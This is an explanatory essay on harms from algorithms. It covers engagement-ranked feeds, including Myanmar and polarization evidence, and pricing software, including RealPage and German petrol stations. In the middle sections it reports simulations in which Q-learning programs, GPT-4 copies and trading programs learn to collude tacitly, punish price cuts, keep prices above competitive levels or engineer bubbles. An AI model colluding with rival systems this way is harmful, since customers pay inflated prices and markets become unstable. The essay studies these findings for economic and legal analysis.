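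An experiment estimates the average effect of a particular change on a group. A small average effect does not prove the jury wrong, because the product may have badly harmed a few people, including the plaintiff. The verdict does not show how many other young users have suffered the same harm, and the appeals are unlikely to, since appeal courts mostly examine whether the trial applied the law correctly.

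### Violence in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against an engagement feed concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, Facebook users had spread posts calling the Rohingya vermin, invaders and terrorists.

A United Nations Human Rights Council fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most internet users, Facebook was the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters that March that social media played a "determining role", but the written report was more cautious and called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts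 and messages had led to discrimination and violence.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta substantially contributed to the abuses against them. Amnesty interviewed Rohingya refugees and drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. According to one of those documents, over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from Facebook's automatic suggestions after people had watched something else.

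That figure is the most direct evidence about ranking in Myanmar, because it describes people who had not searched for the video. But it covers a single video, and the document dates from after the violence of 2017. The "meaningful social interactions" score described in the previous section can't have caused that violence, because Facebook introduced it in January 2018. Facebook had already ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so an earlier version of the algorithm could have had a similar effect, but nobody has published a measurement of that effect.

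Much of the hatred came from an organized campaign. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a secret operation that built large audiences for Facebook pages about pop stars, beauty queens and other popular subjects, then used the pages to spread propaganda. That August, Facebook had removed accounts and pages, some linked to the army, with almost 12 million followers in total. Those followers could have seen the posts even in a chronological feed. Facebook also had very few staff who could read Burmese while the hatred was spreading, so posts that broke its rules stayed up for a long time.

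Myanmar's army bears the most blame, since it planned the propaganda and carried out the killings. Facebook gave the propagandists access to most of the country's online audience and failed to police them. Its ranking probably spread some of their posts further, but the available evidence can't establish whether fewer people would have died if the feed had listed the newest posts first. Myanmar is therefore a weaker example of unintended harm than it first appears, because the people who wrote much of the propaganda intended to cause violence, even though Meta did not.

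Research in Germany comes closer to measuring an effect on violence. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in places with many Facebook users than in places with few. The link weakened during local internet outages, so other differences between the places are less likely to explain it. The study looked at Facebook use in general and cannot separate out the effect of feed ranking.

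### Effects on individuals and on whole societies

Almost every experiment described here changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone around them carried on as before. A simple model shows what this can miss. Let a person's attitude depend on

*af* + *bF*,

where *f* is 1 if the person uses an engagement feed and 0 if not, and *F* is the share of the whole society that does. The constant *a* is the effect of a person's own feed, and *b* is the effect of living among other people who use one. Giving a few thousand people a chronological feed barely changes *F*, which is the same for both groups in any case. The difference between the groups is therefore *a*. If the whole society gave up engagement feeds, attitudes would change by *a* + *b*.

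Suppose an experiment finds that *a* is 0.02 SD. If *b* is 0.30 SD, the total effect of engagement feeds is 0.32 SD, sixteen times what the experiment measured. If *b* is zero, the total is 0.02 SD. If *b* is −0.02 SD, perhaps because hostile posts provoke a backlash among people who hear about them, the total is zero. The experiment's result would be 0.02 SD in all three cases.

*b* is probably not zero. The Polish party that believed Facebook's algorithm had made its posts more negative wrote the same posts for all its followers, including any whom a researcher had moved to a chronological feed. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes how ordinary users who want attention and status also copy the behaviour that algorithms reward. Milli and colleagues warn that over time such adaptation would change the chronological feed too, so their comparison might understate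 the algorithm's full effect.

Other reactions would make the total effect smaller. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar material on other sites and read about as much conspiracy content as before, according to work that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite. If people want angry politics and can easily get it elsewhere, changing every feed on one platform may achieve little.

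These experiments can't measure *b*, so they are not evidence that it is large. Showing that feeds have transformed a society requires data about that society, and some of that data is evidence against a large effect. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022) compared twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Hostility between parties grew fastest in the United States but fell in six of the twelve, even though social media spread in all of them. Feeds might still have a large effect in some countries, depending on their parties and press, but such an effect can't be a general result of having feeds.

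Researchers can sometimes estimate *a* and *b* together by comparing whole communities. Facebook reached US colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students at colleges that had it with students at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened a combined measure of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This estimate includes any effect students had on each other, and it covers young people, whom the deactivation experiments left out. But Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, when most of those colleges already had the site, so very little of the harm can have come from an engagement feed.

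## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without agreement

In simulated markets, economists can test whether pricing algorithms keep prices above the competitive level. They set the sellers' costs and the customers' behaviour themselves, so they can calculate the price that competition would produce and check whether the programs charge more. The effects of engagement feeds are harder to measure, because nobody can observe what society would be like if the feeds had never spread.

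### A market with two sellers

Suppose two kiosks on the same street sell coffee that costs them $1 a cup, and each can charge $2 or $3. If both charge $2, each sells 100 cups a day and makes a profit of $100. If both charge $3, each sells 75 cups and makes $150. If one charges $2 and the other $3, the cheaper kiosk sells 180 cups and makes $180, while the other sells 15 and makes $30.

The competitive price here is $2, because a kiosk earns more that day by charging $2, whatever its rival charges. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both kiosks would choose, is $3. Economists call any price above the competitive level supracompetitive.

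The kiosks could agree to charge $3, which would be illegal in most countries. But they could stay at $3 without an agreement. Suppose each follows a simple rule: charge $3 if the two prices matched yesterday, and $2 if they differed. A kiosk that cuts its price to $2 gains $30 today. Tomorrow both charge $2, so the kiosk that cut its price makes $100 instead of $150, and the day after that both return to $3. If that kiosk values tomorrow's profit at 95% of today's, the cut loses it 0.95 × $50 = $47.50, which is more than the $30 it gains.

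This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to each other, without agreeing or exchanging messages. Economists call the low prices that follow a rival's price cut "punishment", without implying anger or intention.

To measure how close sellers have come to acting as a monopoly, researchers use the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

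If each kiosk makes $140 a day on average, the profit gain is (140 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 0.8, on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect monopoly).

### How Q-learning works

A program can learn a rule like the kiosks' without anyone writing it in, through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table in which each entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action *a* in state *s*. In pricing, the state is usually the last prices that all the sellers charged, and the action is the price to charge next. A kiosk's table would have eight entries, because either of two prices could follow any of the four possible pairs of past prices.

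After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *π* is the profit from the round and *s*′ is the new state, made up of the prices the sellers have just charged. The term max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest entry for that state across all possible next prices *a*′. The discount factor *δ* sets how much later profits count, and the learning rate *α* sets how far one new result moves the old estimate. Both lie between 0 and 1.

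Suppose one kiosk already follows the matching rule and the other is learning, with *δ* at 0.95 and *α* at 0.15. Making $150 every day is worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = $3,000 in total. The learner's table, however, puts the value of cutting to $2 at $3,100. When the learner tries the cut, it earns $180 and moves to a state worth $2,950, which is one day at $100 followed by a return to $3. The entry falls to

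0.85 × 3,100 + 0.15 × (180 + 0.95 × 2,950) ≈ 3,082.

After 12 such tries, the entry drops below $3,000, and from then on the table favours staying at $3, though the program never works out why cutting is a bad idea.

A Q-learning program mostly chooses the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random to learn about the others. These random choices usually become rarer over time. A program learning alone in a stable environment is mathematically guaranteed, under certain conditions, to find the best strategy. The guarantee fails when two programs learn at once, because each keeps changing the market the other is learning about.

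### The 2020 experiment

The idea that independent algorithms might learn to collude appeared around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). It became a major subject of research after *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which Q-learning programs competed in a simulated market. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but in one from 2008 the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, which suggested that they had simply failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices.

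Two programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. If they charged *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller's share of the potential customers was

*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1), where *x* = exp((2 − *p*)/0.25) for each seller,

and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. From this formula, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, and monopoly profit is roughly one and a half times competitive profit. The programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last pair, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

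The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, ending each one once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Across the learning and exploration settings they tried, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the case they studied most closely, it was 0.85, or profits about 44% above the competitive level.

Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The program forced to cut also kept its price low in the next period, although its rival's last price had been high. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable after counting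 the effect of the rival's response.

The high prices also mostly disappeared when punishment could not deter price cuts. Programs with no memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the limited choice of prices would have produced anyway. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses counted for much less, the profit gain fell to 0.16. The gap between available prices could account for about 0.12 of that.

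Adding sellers reduced the effect without removing it. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The gain also fell below 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random, and in those simulations many price cuts were profitable.

### Training time and other objections

At a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years of partly random prices, during which a real shop's costs, products and rivals would all change.

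Calvano and colleagues point out that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that firms could train programs in simulation before using them. But when they tested this idea by matching trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old partner. The gain then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, cites another study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

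*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives the strongest recent answer to the objection about time. Frick used soft actor-critic, a faster learning method that can choose any price in a range and does not have to fill in a table one entry at a time. In a similar two-seller market, the programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or just under six months at five minutes per period, which is much faster than in 2020. However, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

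The results also depend on how much the programs experiment. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude. When a rival often picks prices at random, a program has little chance to learn that one price cut leads to another. The review also reports little evidence that many firms use Q-learning. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software call their algorithms self-learning, but that label covers many methods.

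Other methods have given different results. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists studies that found high prices with bandit algorithms, which learn how well each option pays, and in markets where sellers cannot fully observe each other. It also notes that most research covers only two sellers, while theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes how outcomes vary between families of algorithms and discusses whether regulators should restrict which ones sellers use.

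### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high even when no program would respond to a cut. Suppose two kiosks use identical programs whose only memory is the average daily profit at $2 and at $3. If the programs usually change price on the same days, each will record about $100 for $2 and $150 for $3. Once they stop experimenting, both will stay at $3. A kiosk that cut its price alone would make $180 a day, and its rival would not retaliate, but neither program has cut alone often enough for its $2 average to reflect this.

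Some programs also estimate what they would have earned at prices they did not charge. With both kiosks at $3, such a program would calculate that charging $2 would have earned $180. With both at $2, it would calculate that charging $3 would have earned only $30. Either way it would learn to charge $2. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that in simulations, programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level, while those that also evaluated the alternatives priced competitively. A real firm would need a good estimate of demand to make these calculations.

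*Learning to Charge More* also finds that Q-learning sellers have a positive probability of settling permanently at prices above the competitive level. It warns that tests designed to detect punishment can miss such cases. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes programs that stored too little information to threaten competitors but still reached high prices, though only when their ability to explore was limited.

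A difference in speed can raise prices without any learning. Suppose one kiosk sets its price each morning and the other has a program that instantly matches it. The slower kiosk can no longer gain by undercutting. It makes $100 if both charge $2 and $150 if both charge $3, so it chooses $3. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work showing that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, prices rise for all of them.

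### What counts as learned collusion

Calvano and colleagues would not call the two memoryless kiosks collusive, because they follow the economist Joseph Harrington's 2018 definition of collusion, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. They argue that firms would soon drop programs that fail badly at maximizing profit, so high prices caused by such failures should worry competition authorities less.

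However, a firm might not notice the failure. Each kiosk makes $150 a day, 50% more than it would under competition, so its owner has no obvious reason to replace the program. The owner would discover the mistake only if someone tested a lower price or a rival with better software arrived.

Other economists define collusion by its outcome. In 2024, Harrington and three co-authors proposed a definition that covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term the same way, but warns against equating high prices with collusion when deciding what to regulate.

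Some critics reject both uses of the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) attacks a study of trading programs for finding collusion while denying any agreement, communication or intent. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement. This is a fair complaint about the word's ordinary meaning, and agreement also matters to the courts, but the choice of word does not affect the measured prices or profits.

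The cause of the high prices affects what could lower them. A better program could profit by undercutting the memoryless kiosks, but it would gain little from undercutting a rival that had learned to punish price cuts. Hiding past prices from programs could prevent this punishment, but it would not help with programs that never used past prices.

### Language models that set prices

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can set prices without new training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market like the one from 2020. Each period, each copy received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. It was instructed, in everyday language, to maximize its user's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion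 or retaliation, or that the rival was also a program.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. They ended one with a reminder not to undermine profitability, and in the other they noted that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but much further under the first, where the two sellers' total profit came close to the monopoly level. Some prices even exceeded the monopoly price, which reduces the sellers' profit. A firm could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

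Of the 88,419 sentences of plans in the model's notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The model set substantially higher prices than before. It set lower prices when the sentence was about undercutting the rival or exploring other prices, so the content of the notes mattered. But the model rarely mentioned price wars in its plans, so concern about them is probably only part of the explanation for its high prices.

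In the 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms. The models reached high prices within 300 periods, fast enough to remove one of the main objections to the Q-learning results.

### Trading programs that hold back

The study that Brown criticized, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated a financial market in which speculators know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If an asset worth $10 sells for $9, the speculators can profit by buying it, but their purchases push up the price and reduce the profit on each unit. Each speculator gains by buying more than would be best for the group, much as each kiosk gains by cutting its price, so colluding in this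 market means trading less.

The results depended on the amount of "noise", meaning random trading by people who know nothing about the asset's value. With little noise and many investors who paid no attention to information about its value, two speculator programs reached a profit gain of about 0.75. They traded cautiously and ignored small price moves. When the price moved unexpectedly far, they traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced profits for both. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the profit gain fell to zero, so the high profits depended on watching the price.

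When there was a lot of noise, the programs could not distinguish price moves caused by a rival from those caused by chance. They did not respond to sudden moves, but their profits were still above the competitive level because of a bias in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, the program stopped trading that way, so it never gathered the results that would have corrected its estimate. If the trade had good luck, the program kept trading that way until the luck averaged out. Aggressive trades have the most variable results, so the programs abandoned them too readily. Both speculators earned more because both had become cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the programs that learned to punish.

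The profit gain of 0.75 in this study meant profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% more. A high profit gain can therefore accompany a small rise in profits. The programs also learned slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to meet the researchers' strict test of stability. At a thousand decisions a second, that would take from about one trading day to more than eight years of trading.

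Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, that such experiments should carry over well to real markets because the programs, unlike human subjects, do not know they are in a laboratory. But a program that behaves the same way everywhere can still get different results in a different market. In the 2020 pricing experiment, most of the profit gain disappeared at first when a program was paired with a new partner.

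### Speculators that plan

The same forum paper describes a second project by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which the programs can also plan, using an added component that helps them predict events. Goldstein calls the earlier method "reactive" because those programs only responded to past outcomes. The new project's market also includes investors who buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall.

When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy together and push the price above its new value. The trend-following investors buy too, and the speculators then sell at a profit as the price falls back. In the slides for the talk, Goldstein describes the end of this cycle as a "crash-like reversal".

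A bubble is harder to coordinate than a steady high price. Dou (2026) identifies two obstacles in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*: each speculator gains by abandoning the shared plan once a large bubble has formed, and if a bubble fails to form, it is difficult to punish whoever spoiled it. Without communicating, the programs nevertheless learned rules that overcame both problems. When trend-following was strong, the bubbles they created made the market much less stable. The simulated market includes arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing, but it limits what they can do. The bubbles might be smaller where such traders have more money, as many did in the minutes after the low point of the 2010 crash.

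### How much agency each result needs

Some of these results can occur without agency. A price-matching program follows a fixed rule, and the memoryless kiosks keep prices high because they have learned too little. The same is true of the cautious traders in a noisy market. In Chin's terms, this failure to learn is a hazard of incompetence, so better software should reduce it.

The punishing programs need memory and a learned reaction, but they do not plan. When Calvano and colleagues' programs returned to high prices after a disruption, each one only looked up the last two prices in its table and charged the price with the highest entry. It had no model of its rival and did not calculate what would happen several moves later, so the return to high prices only resembles finding another way to reach a goal. The harm comes from the programs doing their task well. If prices reached the monopoly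 level, customers in the 2020 study's market would pay about 31% more than under competition.

The researchers built the ability to plan into the speculators that created bubbles. Their results show that planning can cause instability on top of the harm from reduced competition, but they are not evidence that a simpler trading program would do the same. The language models are a less clear case because they wrote plans and considered how a rival might respond, but were free to ignore those plans in the next period. They are also general-purpose systems, so their high prices are weaker evidence about narrow software than the high prices of a program that can only set prices.

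## Algorithmic pricing in fuel, housing and the courts

In real markets, pricing software could keep prices high in two ways. Each seller may run its own program, and the programs may adapt to each other's prices, as they did in the simulations. Or rivals may send their data to one outside company, whose software recommends prices to all of them. If that software is designed to maximize their combined profit, prices can rise even though no program has learned anything about a rival. Lawyers call the second arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the rivals (the spokes) have agreed among themselves to follow the outside company (the hub).

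Only the first way resembles learned collusion. The main field evidence for it comes from German petrol stations, while the evidence on shared services comes mostly from American apartment buildings.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which passes the data on to apps and websites. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, pricing software using AI became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there is no public list of the stations that bought it.

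The researchers therefore inferred adoption from changes in three measures of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, the average size of those changes, and how fast it responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week with the clearest break from the station's earlier behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in the middle of 2017.

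Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might buy the software and also raise profits in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may help pay for software at all its stations, and its decision should not depend on conditions at any one of them. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%.

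The effect depended on competition. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no rival in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, compared with postcodes where neither had. If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations without rivals, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

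Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station undercut the cheaper one less often than before, as one would expect if rivals matched every cut.

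Because of the delay, the higher margins for two stations that adopted in mid-2017 would have begun in mid-2018. The data ends that December, and six months is too short to tell whether the increase lasted.

The estimated increase in markets where every station adopted was 28% in the 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues and 38% a year later. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, summarized the version accepted by a journal in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version used four signs of adoption, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. It put the increase at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations. MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gave 30%. The effect is in the same direction in every version, but its size is less certain than any single figure suggests.

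With this design, the researchers cannot confirm that any particular station used the software. A new manager might change a station's pricing in two ways within a month, and a head office that promotes software might introduce other policies at the same time. The researchers also could not see which software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems. If both stations in a postcode used it, that program may have coordinated their prices, without two separate programs learning to avoid competition. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey stations' software to settle this. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

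### How RealPage's software recommends rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The newer product, AI Revenue Management, uses one model to predict whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat and two to predict whether existing tenants will renew. The software combines these predictions with other information to estimate supply and demand at a building and recommend a rent. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), uses data that landlords enter themselves.

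RealPage says it uses the pooled data to estimate the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of tenants a landlord would lose by raising the rent 1%. In a textbook model, a landlord whose cost per flat is *c* and whose elasticity is *ε* makes the most profit at

rent = *c* × *ε*/(*ε* − 1).

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates a median elasticity of 3.26 for a single building. With costs of $1,000 a month, the formula gives a rent of about $1,442. Landlords acting as a group would face a lower elasticity, because some tenants who left one of the group's buildings would move into another. If the group's elasticity were 3, the best rent would be $1,500. Software could use the same pooled data to find each landlord's own best rent or the group's, and RealPage has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell which its software does.

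RealPage responds, in a company document that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, that supply and demand at a landlord's own building matter much more than competitors' rents. The company says that the data from other landlords is anonymous and that a landlord may follow, change or ignore any recommendation. By this account, higher rents reflect a more accurate estimate of demand.

The Justice Department alleged that RealPage also built in rules, called guardrails, which overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cites further allegations from the department's complaint that RealPage pressed landlords to accept recommendations automatically and required those who rejected one to give a business reason for each floor plan. Landlords reportedly accepted 80–90% of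 recommendations.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim compared RealPage's explanation with the alternative, that landlords using the software priced as a group. Their data covered apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software. By 2019, adopters managed about a quarter of the buildings.

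Some of the evidence supports RealPage. During the recession of 2008–10, buildings using RealPage's software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014–16, they had higher rents and more empty flats. Landlords who were only coordinating rents would not have cut them faster than their competitors in a recession.

When more buildings in a neighbourhood used the same software, landlords using it charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Better forecasting does not explain this, because if the software had only helped landlords to follow demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The number of nearby buildings using a different company's software made no significant difference.

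The researchers then modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between flats, and tested whether the observed rents fitted better with each owner maximizing its own profit or with all users of the same software maximizing their joint profit. For 2009–17, joint profit maximization fitted significantly better among users of YieldStar and among users of LRO, which a separate company owned until RealPage bought it in December 2017. The researchers found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. This suggests that the pattern came from something the users of each product had in common, rather than from programs learning to collude with whichever rivals they competed with.

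Pooled confidential data may not be the whole explanation, because LRO relied on it much less than YieldStar did. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest several others. For example, the software might underestimate how readily tenants leave and so recommend rents that are too high, even if nobody intended it to coordinate prices. They could not inspect the code, and they take no position on how the coordinated prices arose or whether they were legal. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that shared information can change rents even without collusion, and proposes a way to distinguish the two.

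In 2019, the difference between the two assumptions was worth about $25 a month per flat. RealPage's products covered about 4.2 million flats, so the total would be about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim put the yearly total higher, at $1.5 billion.

The White House economists' estimate was much higher, at $70 a month, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. They assumed that landlords were coordinating, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier work as support, and calculated what coordination would cost. Their figure is therefore not separate evidence of coordination. They also had only averages for whole metropolitan areas, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim had data on individual buildings. Neither estimate includes buildings without the software, whose owners may raise rents when competitors do, so both teams think the true total is higher than their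 figure.

### The cases against RealPage

In 2022 ProPublica reported on how RealPage helped landlords set rents, and tenants soon sued the company and about 50 large landlords. The tenants relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal in themselves. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which requires a detailed look at whether the agreement harmed competition.

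The federal court in Tennessee that heard the tenants' cases chose the rule of reason. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court saw coordination on prices in the tenants' claims but thought it differed from ordinary price-fixing, because the landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, still made some pricing decisions themselves, and could not punish anyone who left. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has since approved settlements with the tenants, so no trial will decide whether the defendants fixed rents.

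The Justice Department and eight states brought their own case in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive data through RealPage and agreed to use software that aligned their prices. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement under which the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

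Under the settlement, the software may, with narrow exceptions, use only the landlord's own data and public information to recommend a rent. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' private data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Its current models must not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. If the software limits how far a rent can move, the limit must be the same for increases and cuts, and each landlord must choose it separately. RealPage agreed to follow these terms while the court considered them, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

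In May 2026 the government defended its settlement with RealPage against criticism from a group that wanted tougher enforcement, as Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*. RealPage argued that the settlement had left the states with nothing to pursue, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

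### The hotel ruling and the need for an agreement

The first federal appeals decision on pricing software, the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), concerned hotels in Las Vegas. Guests complained that competing hotels had all licensed software from Cendyn and that room prices had then gone up. They said Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. But the hotels had adopted the software over about ten years, and on appeal the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to use it. They also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms.

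The court ruled against the guests. It held that competitors may independently buy the same software, and that higher prices afterwards do not by themselves make those purchases illegal. The American Antitrust Institute asked for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). The ruling does not settle cases in which a supplier pools its customers' private data, as RealPage allegedly did. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, courts are also still deciding whether it is enough to allege that each user of a program knew its rivals were using it too.

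The law has good reasons to require an agreement. Every shop watches its competitors' prices, and a judge could hardly order it to stop. When people conspire, they usually have to communicate, and their emails or meetings help a court tell conspiracy from ordinary business. Two programs that have learned not to undercut each other leave no such evidence, and their owners may never have spoken. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a company that independently adopts pricing software does not break competition law. If the German programs did learn separately, two stations could have raised their margins by 38% without doing anything a court would punish. Terms like those in the RealPage settlement would not help either, since they allow the use of public information, and German petrol prices are public.

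Authorities could instead regulate the program itself. Clark and Ershov note that a program's pricing rules are in its code rather than hidden in someone's head. Authorities could prohibit rules that encourage collusion. They could also test software in simulated markets before sellers use it, and flag any program that punishes a rival for cutting prices. Such a test would miss programs like the memoryless kiosks, which kept prices high without punishing anyone. In 2018, a German government advisory body proposed that, if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, companies already found to have broken competition law should have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. Under its proposal, the law could also cover the software's suppliers.

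Shared pricing services may need different rules. McQuade (2025) argues that current US law does not deal adequately with RealPage's methods, and that new laws should target the essential features of those methods without burdening the rest of the software.

### State laws and the California fuel lawsuit

New York and California passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law applies only to housing. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords, so a case does not require proof that the landlords spoke to each other.

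California's law, AB 325, covers all industries. Companies may not use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another business into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. This is narrower than the ban on shared pricing algorithms that PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes. The law also makes it easier to bring a case to court. A complaint has to make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. However, two sellers whose separate programs had learned to keep prices high would not have made an agreement.

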